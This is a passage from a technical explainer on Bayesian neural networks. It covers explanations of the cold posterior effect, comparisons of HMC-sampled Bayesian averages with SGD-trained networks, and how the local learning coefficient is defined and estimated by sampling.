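This is the likelihood at a temperature of 1/S. With ten labellers, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 has a curated likelihood of 0.35, and one that gives it 0.6 has a curated likelihood of 0.006. The ratio between the two is about 58, compared with 1.5 under the standard likelihood.

Aitchison's model also provides an answer to Wenzel and colleagues' objection that cold likelihoods don't add up to 1 over the possible labels. With two labels at probability 0.5 each and S = 10, the sum is 0.002. In the model, the missing 0.998 is the probability that the labellers disagree and the image is thrown away. A full Bayesian treatment would include the discarded images, but nobody has them, so the best temperature need not be exactly 1/S, and in his simulations it was only roughly 1/S.

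Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer labels each. He compared randomly selected images with a curated set on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and the loss by a factor of about three on the curated images, but by only about 20 per cent on the random ones. In another test, he trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using either the single official label or about 50 human labels for each. Cooling had a large effect with one label and almost none with 50. He concedes that this is unsurprising, since 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, much as cooling would. So the result fits any explanation in which the standard likelihood is too weak. Adding random errors to the labels removed the effect and eventually reversed it.

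Noci and colleagues found strong evidence against curation as the main cause of the original result. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, are both curated, yet T = 1 was close to optimal on both without augmentation. The researchers then imitated curation by using copies of a trained network as the labellers. This produced a cold posterior effect, but only when they curated the test images as well as the training images.

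### Too much assumed label noise

Curated labels are a special case of a more general mismatch between assumed and actual label noise. Adlam and colleagues argue that the usual priors for Bayesian neural networks imply far more random error in the labels than benchmark datasets contain. A researcher can set the noise variance directly in regression, but the standard likelihood for classification has no such setting.

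Kapoor and colleagues show how strong the assumption can be. Suppose that, before seeing the label of a training image, every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. After one label, the expected probability of that label is 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. With ten classes this is 18 per cent, even for an image in the training set. Cooling the likelihood to temperature T counts the label 1/T times and changes the expected probability to

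(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

which is 92 per cent for T = 0.01. The prior of a real network doesn't make all probabilities equally plausible, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the error.

A different prior can have the same effect without cooling. A Dirichlet prior with concentration α assigns class probabilities ŷ₁, …, ŷ_C a density proportional to Π ŷₖ^(α−1). When α is below 1, it favours predictions that put nearly all the probability on a few classes. After one label, the expected probability of the observed class is (α + 1)/(Cα + 1), which is again 92 per cent for ten classes and α = 0.01. Kapoor and colleagues used a Gaussian approximation of this model on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. Its performance hardly depended on the temperature, and T = 1 was nearly optimal.

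### The prior on the weights

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior on the weights was the cause. When they drew networks from it, each network assigned almost all CIFAR-10 images to a few classes. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, which grew stronger in larger networks.

Noci and colleagues ran a more direct test. The log-likelihood adds up over the training examples, while the prior counts once, so a smaller dataset gives the prior more influence. They trained on random subsets of SVHN with 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation, and kept the number of sampling steps the same. The effect appeared and was stronger for smaller subsets. Curation can't explain this trend, because a random subset is as curated as the full dataset.

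The same pattern appeared on a toy problem with two overlapping clusters of points, where the best boundary is a straight line. With 32 points, the T = 1 posterior produced a more complicated boundary than the cold posterior. Batch noise did not cause this, because the gradients were computed on the full data. The network could represent the straight line, but the prior apparently gave too much weight to needlessly complicated functions.

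A prior that makes confident predictions doesn't necessarily produce a confident posterior. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) varied the scale of the Gaussian prior for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Networks drawn from the prior ranged from very low to very high confidence, but posterior samples at T = 1 had low confidence at every prior scale tested.

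Marek and colleagues therefore applied a Dirichlet prior to the network's predictions on the training images. The plain version fails because its density grows without limit as any predicted class probability ŷₖ approaches zero. Weights can grow without limit in that direction, and the total probability is infinite. To prevent this, they replaced any log ŷₖ below a limit, such as −10, with that limit. With this prior at T = 1 and with data augmentation, lowering the Dirichlet parameter α raised the training accuracy from 88 to 99 per cent and the test accuracy from 89 to almost 94 per cent, nearly matching a cold posterior.

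This shows that an ordinary Bayesian posterior can predict well on CIFAR-10, but there were problems with the sampling. Below α = 0.8, chains from random starting points collapsed to 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. The prior gives higher density to confident predictions of any class, so the gradient could push a network towards whichever wrong class it already favoured. Chains worked at lower α only if they started from a network that already classified every training image correctly. In a plane through three trained networks, the network with the highest posterior density had a training accuracy of 10 per cent. The good results may therefore depend on chains staying near their starting points, as with the ensembles of short chains in the previous section.

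Marek and colleagues also constructed a prior that imitates cooling more exactly. For each training image, it multiplies the density by (max ŷₖ)^(1/T − 1), where max ŷₖ is the network's highest predicted probability. If the network gives the correct class the highest probability, multiplying this factor by the ordinary likelihood ŷ gives ŷ^(1/T), the cold likelihood. At T = 0.1 and ŷ = 0.9, this is 0.9⁹ × 0.9 = 0.35, the same value as for ten labellers who agree. But this prior has so many local peaks that their samplers fail on it, whereas a cold posterior is easy to sample.

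### Underfitting

Data augmentation, curation and bad priors can all make the T = 1 posterior underfit the training data. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the cold posterior effect cannot occur without underfitting. A wrong prior or likelihood therefore produces the effect only if it makes the posterior underfit.

A short calculation shows why cooling is a remedy for underfitting. If only the likelihood is tempered, with inverse temperature β = 1/T, the average log-likelihood of the training data changes with β at the rate

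d/dβ E[log p(D|w)] = Var[log p(D|w)]

where the mean and variance are taken over the tempered posterior. A variance is never negative, so cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. It improves predictions on new data only if the fit was too loose to begin with. In Marek and colleagues' experiment, a training accuracy of 88 per cent on almost noiseless labels was clearly too loose.

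The needlessly complicated boundaries that Noci and colleagues describe are compatible with underfitting, though they may sound more like overfitting. The samples can be complicated in different ways and still, on average, give the training labels too little probability. Underfitting describes the problem but doesn't fully explain it, since the term doesn't identify which part of the model is responsible.

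The thesis also shows that a tempered posterior is a Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. On this view, tuning T means choosing a better model. This gives cold posteriors a Bayesian justification, but it doesn't justify the original T = 1 model.

### The state of the debate

Kapoor and colleagues think the effect nearly disappears without augmentation, while Noci and colleagues think it is a symptom with many causes. Both groups accept that augmentation alone can cause it. Kapoor and colleagues add that no realistic model is exactly right, so nobody should expect T = 1 to be the best setting in general. Both groups include researchers who worked on the original studies. Izmailov co-wrote the papers by Kapoor and by Marek, and two of Wenzel's co-authors worked on Noci's.

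Later work has not settled on a single cause. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a challenge to both samplers and priors, and cites evidence that removing augmentation doesn't eliminate it for every architecture. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) studies tempering in linear networks. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the effect in reinforcement learning, where human curation of labels can't be responsible because the network learns from its own experience which actions are rewarded. Colder posteriors clearly performed better on a set of miniature video games, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures.

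*Priors Matter* also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, tempering makes no difference to predictions when the dataset is large enough. For example, in a model with one weight, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.01. Cooling to T = 0.1 reduces it to about 0.003, but both values are too small to noticeably affect predictions. Large networks can be far from this large-data limit because they often have more weights than training examples, and so can reinforcement learning agents, because they start with hardly any data.

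### Evidence about samplers or about models?

The cold posterior effect is mainly evidence about models rather than samplers. Researchers can turn it on or off by changing the data augmentation, labels, dataset size or prior while keeping the same sampler, and it occurs in a model that needs no sampler. The main exception is the IMDB result, which may have come from the sampler's settings or from the prior. The published comparisons don't separate the two.

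The conclusion that T = 1 is fine is also limited to test data that resemble the training data. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits, HMC at T = 1 lost accuracy much faster than SGD, and cooling to T = 0.001 closed the gap.

The absence of a cold posterior effect also does not show that a sampler has covered the posterior. Lowering the temperature T changes both the distribution a chain is meant to sample and how the chain moves. If a barrier is 5 units of energy high, the density at its top is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, of the density at the bottom when T = 1, but only e⁻⁵⁰ when T = 0.1. A cold chain therefore tends to stay around one good solution, and as T approaches zero, a collection of such chains becomes a deep ensemble. A temperature sweep compares samplers that explore to different degrees, so the temperature with the best score may not be the one at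 which exact sampling would predict best.

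## Do Bayesian averages generalise worse than networks trained by SGD?

Some researchers doubt that the chains in the 2021 HMC study sampled the posterior properly, because the study found that its Bayesian averages generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. They argue that Bayesian updating is the best possible way to learn from data, so something must have gone wrong in the sampling.

The critics base their diagnosis on a volume account of generalisation, in which a network's architecture maps exponentially more weight settings to simple functions than to complicated ones. Simple functions therefore fill large regions of weight space, so almost any training method ends up with one, and simple functions tend to generalise well. A correct sampler would spend most of its time in these large regions, but the critics suspect that the HMC chains jumped rapidly between regions and oversampled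 small ones. They cite the very large R-hat values of some weights. They give little credit to the good R-hat values for predictions, because the posterior is a distribution over weights.

### What the HMC study measured

The first thing to check is whether SGD really won. These are the accuracies that Izmailov and colleagues reported for a ResNet-20 trained without data augmentation:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
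|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% |

On ordinary test images, HMC beat a single SGD network by 6 points. The deep ensemble is a fairer comparison, because averaging helps any method, and HMC beat it by about a point. HMC also had the best accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, and on the film reviews. So the critics' premise is wrong for test data that resemble the training data.

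Later results are similar, though the margins are small. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling reached 91 per cent accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 90 per cent for a deep ensemble, and that both methods reached 77 per cent with a vision transformer.

SGD does look better in practice, because it can use data augmentation. With augmentation, the SGD network in the 2020 cold posterior study was 92.2 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, higher than anything in the table, but this isn't a comparison of two methods trained on the same data.

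HMC lost its lead only on the corrupted images, which cover 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. On average it trailed a single SGD network by 0.13 points, much less than the variation between SGD runs. But the single network was clearly better at high intensities, and the deep ensemble beat HMC by 6 points overall.

HMC did slightly better than the deep ensemble on at least one task involving unfamiliar data. Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether the networks were less confident about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. Given one image of each kind, HMC was more confident about the CIFAR-10 image 88 per cent of the time, and the deep ensemble 85 per cent.

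### What Bayesian optimality promises

Even if a Bayesian average clearly generalised worse than a network trained by SGD, that would not prove that the sampling was wrong. As the previous section explained, the Bayesian average is guaranteed to have the lowest expected loss only if the prior and likelihood are right, and only on average over many tasks. Under the same conditions, choosing its most probable label gives the highest expected accuracy.

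Suppose two functions, A and B, fit the training data equally well, but the prior makes A nine times as probable as B. If A labels a test image "cat" and B labels it "dog", the Bayesian average gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. If A is the true function in 90 per cent of such tasks, no method can be more accurate than always answering "cat". But if B is nearly always the true function in the tasks people care about, a training method that happens to favour B will do much better than the Bayesian average.

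The labels of real photographs don't come from a network with random Gaussian weights, so the usual prior is wrong to some degree. SGD can therefore generalise better than an exact Bayesian average if its bias towards some well-fitting networks over others suits real tasks better than the prior does.

A wrong prior does more harm when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The training data correct much of the prior's error on familiar inputs, but there may be no data to correct it on inputs unlike any in the training set. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, a Gaussian prior on its weights allows that lighting it up could change the label. But the test set correctly labels a photograph of a cat with noise in one corner as a cat. The guarantee would cover corrupted images if the prior and the likelihood were right for every possible input, but it doesn't apply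 here because those assumptions are false for these images.

### Two regions of unequal volume

The critics' diagnosis also has a problem. Suppose the posterior consists of two regions of equal density, one with nine times the volume of the other. The large region should get 90 per cent of the samples, by the earlier rule that a region's weight is proportional to Z_k. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) also derives this rule.

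Let a be the probability that a chain in the large region moves to the small one at the next step, and b the probability of the reverse move. The accept-or-reject test makes the two flows equal under the posterior:

0.9 × a = 0.1 × b

The chain therefore leaves the small region nine times as readily as the large one. In the long run it spends a fraction b/(a + b) = 0.9 of its time in the large region, however often it jumps. It would divide its time equally only if a = b, which the test rules out.

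A chain can still get the weights wrong in a run of limited length. If it starts in the small region, its chance of being in the large one after t steps is

0.9 × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.09, this is 0.895 after 50 steps, so a chain that jumps freely between the regions soon gives each nearly the right weight. With a = 0.00001 and b = 0.00009, it is only 0.02 after 240 steps, the number of samples that each CIFAR-10 chain kept. If three such chains all start in the small region, there is a 94 per cent chance that none leaves it in those 240 steps, and they would then agree with each other on the wrong weights.

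Izmailov and colleagues applied the accept-or-reject test at every iteration after burn-in. If their chains had moved freely between regions, they would not have given small regions too much weight in the long run. The chains could therefore have overweighted small regions only by not reaching the larger ones or by visiting them too rarely.

The large R-hat values also suggest that the chains moved too little rather than too much. If they had jumped rapidly among the same regions, R-hat would have been close to 1 for the weights as well. Much of the disagreement between chains may come from relabelled copies, which make the same predictions, but Hoffman's point about the test inputs implies that relabelling can't be the whole explanation. The critics are right that the chains did not cover the whole posterior, but they have no evidence that the missing parts are large or that including them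 would have helped on corrupted images.

### Does SGD behave like a Bayesian sampler?

The volume account can be tested without HMC. If it is correct, the networks that SGD finds should resemble random draws from all the networks that fit the data.

The idea that SGD resembles sampling has a local version and a global one. The local version, from *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), is that SGD with a constant learning rate moves to an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with the right settings the distribution of its positions approximates a posterior. This describes how SGD behaves around one solution, but not which solution it finds.

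Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the global version. They trained a wide network to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and stopped once it classified all of them correctly. They treated the list of labels it gave to 100 test images as the network's function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They repeated the training a million times and counted how often each function appeared.

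For the Bayesian side, they used a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. They could draw independent samples from its posterior without a Markov chain, so mixing was not a concern.

The two distributions were very similar. They shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of SGD's runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian samples. For the most common functions, the probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian samples and 1.88 per cent for SGD. But Adam, a variant of SGD, had a lower error than the Bayesian samples on a small dataset of ionosphere measurements, 4.59 per cent compared with 5.41 per cent. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser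 has second-order effects.

The agreement is less remarkable than it might seem with 10³⁰ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. Two methods that are most likely to misclassify the same few images will agree closely on the probabilities of most of the common functions. With error rates below 2 per cent, most images are easy for both methods, so only a few of the 100 probabilities really test the agreement.

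The Gaussian process also only approximates a network of finite width. In the same digit experiment, Mingard and colleagues included the neural tangent kernel, a theoretical model of gradient descent on infinitely wide networks. It missed functions that made up 22.5 per cent of the Bayesian samples and 34.2 per cent of the SGD runs, yet its average error, 1.69 per cent, was close to that of the other two methods. Methods with similar error rates can therefore find substantially different functions.

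### Finding networks by random guessing

A more direct test is to draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly. This method, called Guess and Check, produces independent, exact samples from a posterior whose likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. It has no burn-in, step size or barriers to cross, but the number of guesses it needs grows quickly with the number of training examples. A network that labels images at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting 16 binary labels right, and about a 1 in 4 billion chance of getting 32 right.

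Chiang and colleagues used this method in 2022 to support what they called the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks that generalise well occupy much more of weight space than networks that fit the training data but generalise badly. They reported that networks found by guessing generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD, although *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the tasks were very simple.

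Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the similarity between SGD and guessing to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. They trained 2,000 networks on the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and found another 2,000 by guessing weights. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, its average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent, against 82.8 per cent for guessing. With a standard starting scale, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

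The scale matters because, in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number. Making all the weights in a five-layer network five times larger therefore makes its outputs 5⁵ = 3,125 times larger. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, it is extremely confident and the loss is close to zero. SGD then has almost no gradient to follow and stops improving the network, even if some images lie very close to the boundary between the classes. Guessing is unaffected, because scaling the outputs doesn't change which one is largest.

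Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Making the networks wider improved SGD but had little effect on guessing, which is strong evidence that SGD adds a bias of its own. Making them deeper harmed both methods similarly, so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

However, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guessing generalises better as depth increases in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The effect of depth evidently varies with the setting.

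### What happens with more data?

Guessing becomes hopeless beyond a few dozen images. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 images in ten classes by counting networks instead of waiting for a lucky guess. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or +1, so the total number of networks was finite. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

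1. Start with the same value of g for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few weights, which changes the accuracies to A′ and Q′. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)).
3. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor f greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce f and continue.

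The walk visits each combination in proportion to the true number of networks divided by the estimate g, so if it visits all combinations equally often, g is proportional to the true number. Pakman and colleagues then used g to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data. In high dimensions, nearly all random draws from these networks would have close to this accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours.

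For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent, all data | Gradient descent, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The 12 comparisons covered three networks, two datasets and both kinds of training. In every one, gradient descent's lead was smaller with 600 images than with 30, though in four it grew again between 300 and 600. At 600 images the lead was still between 5 and 14 points. Training on all the data at once usually did better than training on small batches, so batch noise can't be the main source of the advantage.

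Pakman and colleagues think SGD's shrinking lead could reconcile earlier results. Peleg and Hein used very little data and found a large advantage for SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as SGD networks or better.

The trend is less clear in error rates. For the basic network on digits, a typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by full-data gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Gradient descent's lead in accuracy on digits therefore shrank partly because both accuracies were approaching 100 per cent. On images of clothing, the ratio of errors fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

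These experiments show that SGD can produce better networks than a random draw, but they compare individual networks, whereas a Bayesian average combines many. If three networks are each right 83 per cent of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 92 per cent of the time. Real networks share many errors, so the gain is smaller, but the average can still beat an SGD network even when its individual members do not. Izmailov and colleagues report that individual HMC samples were worse than SGD networks, but their average was better on ordinary test images.

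### A theory of how SGD departs from the posterior

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to explain why SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler but also differs from one. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights drift more slowly than in ordinary random motion. Some good solutions are hard to reach, so SGD finds them less often than their posterior probability implies.

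In their model, the probability of finding SGD at weights w in a small region is proportional to

exp(−γL(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

Here L is the loss, γ is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient, d describes how quickly SGD spreads through the region, and ξ is the length scale at which one measures the motion. D acts like a temperature that depends on the local geometry. With ξ = 0.5, D is 1 where λ = d and 4 where λ = 2d.

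To test this, they trained many small networks on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did. After they adjusted for accessibility, the two distributions almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (identical distributions have a divergence of 0).

This is weak support for the theory. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking how well the theoretical distribution fitted the observed one, so some of the agreement comes from the fit. They also used SGLD, which has its own biases, to approximate the true posterior. The theory describes how SGD settles within a region, so it doesn't address whether SGD finds the right regions.

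### Why corrupted images hurt the Bayesian average

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the best explanation for why HMC does worse than SGD on corrupted images. It attributes this to weights that the training data don't constrain, rather than to bad sampling. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the pixels near the border are black in every image and have the value zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, and every posterior sample has a different random value for it. SGD with a penalty on large weights approximates the peak of the posterior, where the weight is zero.

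The difference matters only when those pixels are nonzero. Suppose there are 100 of them, each weight has a prior variance of 1/100, and the test images contain noise with a standard deviation of 3. The pixels' contribution to a hidden unit's input then has a variance of about 100 × 3² × 1/100 = 9 across posterior samples, whereas in the SGD network they contribute nothing.

Averaging the samples doesn't remove the disturbance, because the network is nonlinear. For example, a ReLU unit whose undisturbed input is 0 should output 0. With random disturbances of variance 9 added to its input, its average output is about 1.2, because the unit passes on the positive disturbances and blocks the negative ones. The disturbances would cancel in a model that is linear in its weights.

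The posterior matches the prior in any direction in which the training inputs never vary, and black pixels are only the simplest case. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in the training images, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, are also affected when the small patches of an image never vary in some direction.

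Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digit images in selected directions. Noise in the 50 directions that varied most in the training data affected HMC and SGD about equally. Noise in the 50 directions that varied least badly damaged HMC's predictions but hardly affected SGD's. In these low-variance directions, the spread of the HMC weights matched the prior almost exactly, as it should in an accurate sample, so a better sampler would have the same weakness.

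Bayesian averages can lose much more accuracy than SGD-trained networks when images are corrupted. On CIFAR-10 images pixelated at the highest intensity, the ResNet-20 average from the original HMC study was 44 per cent accurate, while SGD reached 69 per cent. On clean images, HMC had been more than 5 percentage points more accurate than SGD.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average networks near peaks of the posterior, where the free weights are close to zero. This protection comes mainly from the penalty on large weights, since SGD without it would leave the free weights at their random starting values. A less accurate approximation to the posterior can therefore be more robust than HMC.

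If the prior causes the problem, changing it should help. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues gave the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is small. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to zero. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions of both digits and CIFAR-10 images. HMC still did worse than a single SGD network when the images' contrast changed, and the prior made little difference for a convolutional network on digits. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but improved results little overall. First-layer weights that the training data don't constrain are thus a major cause of the problem, but probably not the only one.

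The same reasoning predicts that a Bayesian average can be less accurate than SGD on clean images when there are very few training examples, because many directions that matter at test time will not have varied in training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found this on handwritten digits. With 50 training images, HMC was 53.4 per cent accurate and SGD 66.4. With 100 images, the figures were 65.4 and 74.3, and with 1,000 they were practically equal, at 90.3 and 90.2. SGD's lead in the guessing experiments was also largest when data were scarce, but free weights can't fully explain that lead, because Peleg and Hein trained their SGD networks without a penalty on large weights.

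## What is a local learning coefficient, and how does sampling estimate it?

Weights that the training data don't constrain can spoil a Bayesian average on unfamiliar images, and some interpretability researchers want to measure them. The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, describes how much the weights around one trained network can vary before the loss gets worse. Researchers estimate it at successive checkpoints because changes in it often accompany changes in what the network can do.

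### Volume scaling

The definition uses the population loss L(w), which is the expected loss on fresh data, instead of the training loss L_n(w), which is the average over the n training examples. Let w* be a local minimum of L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most L(w*) + ε. In this section ε is a tolerance for extra loss, not a step size. As ε goes to zero,

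V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. A low λ therefore means the volume shrinks slowly and the solution is highly degenerate. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

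Three simple losses, each with its minimum at zero, show how this works:

- For L = w², the condition w² ≤ ε allows an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shortens this interval by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for w².
- For L = w₁²w₂² in a square with sides of length 2, the area is 2ε^(1/2)(−log ε) + 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

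The last loss is for the network f(x) = abx with a true slope of zero, whose best weights form a cross. With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives the area of 0.224 found earlier around the centre of the cross. At (3, 0), on one of the arms, λ is also 1/2 but m is 1. The area there is much smaller because its formula has no logarithm and a smaller constant, and λ reflects neither difference.

If a loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, its λ is the sum of the terms' λ values, so w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If it is a product of such terms, its λ is the smallest of their values, so w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. Other losses require a change of variables. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the example of a small neural network with loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Replacing c with c′ = ab + c leaves volumes unchanged and turns the loss into c′² + a²b⁴, so λ = 1/2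 + 1/4 = 3/4.

If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, a theorem by Hironaka guarantees a change of variables that makes the extra loss locally a product of powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ) in the new variables u₁, …, u_d. The change multiplies volumes by a factor proportional to the product of |uⱼ|^(hⱼ). The coefficient λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of variables that attain it. For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²) and a volume factor of |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. For most real networks, nobody knows how to find the right variables in practice.

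### Why networks have less than d/2

In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a single best point. The nearly optimal parameters fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The steepness of the loss affects only c.

Each weight thus contributes 1/2 to λ in an ordinary model. In a neural network, a direction in which the loss stays constant contributes nothing, and one in which the loss rises like w⁴ contributes 1/4. The network f(x) = abx has two weights, but at (1, 1) with a true slope of 1 it has λ = 1/2 instead of 1, because moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the network's output. Twice λ is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, although it may not be a whole number.

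The coefficient is the same at (10, 0.1), where the band of good weights is seven times narrower. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays within fixed limits. Flatness measures based on the curvature of the loss can change when ReLU units are rescaled, even if the network's function stays the same.

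The coefficient λ measures how precisely a particular model's weights must be set to implement a function, so a low λ doesn't mean that the function itself is simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the squared error grows like w¹⁶, so the lookup table has λ = 1/16, while the identity function has λ = 1/2.

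### What λ controls

The Bayesian importance of λ comes from the free energy, F = −log p(D), where p(D) is the total of prior times likelihood over all weights. Watanabe's theory, called singular learning theory, shows that for large n

F = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

where w₀ is a best weight setting and R_n is a random term that doesn't grow with n. The logarithm has a simple explanation. With n examples, the data can barely distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of weights that close to the best is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this is λ log n. In an ordinary model the term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the widely used Bayesian information criterion.

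Restricting the total to one region gives Z_k, which determines the region's correct weight in a Bayesian average. Suppose the loss per example is 0.01 lower in region A than in region B, but λ is 50 in A and 20 in B. Ignoring smaller terms, the logarithm of Z_B/Z_A is 30 log n − 0.01n. With 10,000 examples this is 176, so B has practically all the probability. With 50,000 it is −175, so A has practically all of it. More data can make the posterior jump from a simpler solution to a more accurate one.

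Murfet, who co-wrote the paper with Lau, adds in a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*) that λ also governs generalisation. The expected loss of the Bayesian average on new data exceeds its minimum by about λ/n. He acknowledges that nobody has established the corresponding result for a single network trained by SGD.

### Turning an average loss into λ

Measuring a volume directly is infeasible in high dimensions, but λ also determines how much the loss rises, on average, when a sampler perturbs the weights. The standard estimator is

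λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

where E is the average over weights near w*, sampled with the likelihood raised to the power β.

This is exact for the one-weight examples. Suppose L_n is w⁴ and the prior is flat, so the sampling density is proportional to exp(−nβw⁴). The gradient of its logarithm is −4nβw³. As in the earlier convergence check, the average of w times this gradient must be −1, so 4nβ E[w⁴] = 1 and λ̂ = nβ E[w⁴] = 1/4. For w², the same argument gives 2nβ E[w²] = 1 and λ̂ = 1/2.

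If the volume V(ε) of weights with an extra loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the volume with an extra loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Sampling weights this volume by exp(−nβt), so the extra loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². Multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

The estimate is no longer exact when the volume formula contains a logarithm. For w₁²w₂² in the square, with n = 50,000 and β = 1/log n, a perfect sampler would give λ̂ = 0.40 instead of 0.5. With a million examples, it would still give 0.42. A better sampler can't remove this error because it comes from the estimator.

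### Watanabe's theorem

Real samplers use the training loss, which differs randomly from the population loss. Watanabe proved that if β = β₀/log n for some positive constant β₀, then

E[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + a term that stays bounded

where U_n is a random number that depends on the dataset, averages zero and becomes Gaussian for large n. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) and multiplying by β gives λ plus a random error of U_n √(λβ/2) and a remainder of order β. Both shrink to zero as n grows, but only as fast as powers of 1/log n. The variance of U_n is below 1 if the model can represent the true distribution. With 50,000 examples, β₀ = 1 and λ = 100, the random error then has a standard deviation of at most about 2. Running the sampler for longer doesn't reduce it.

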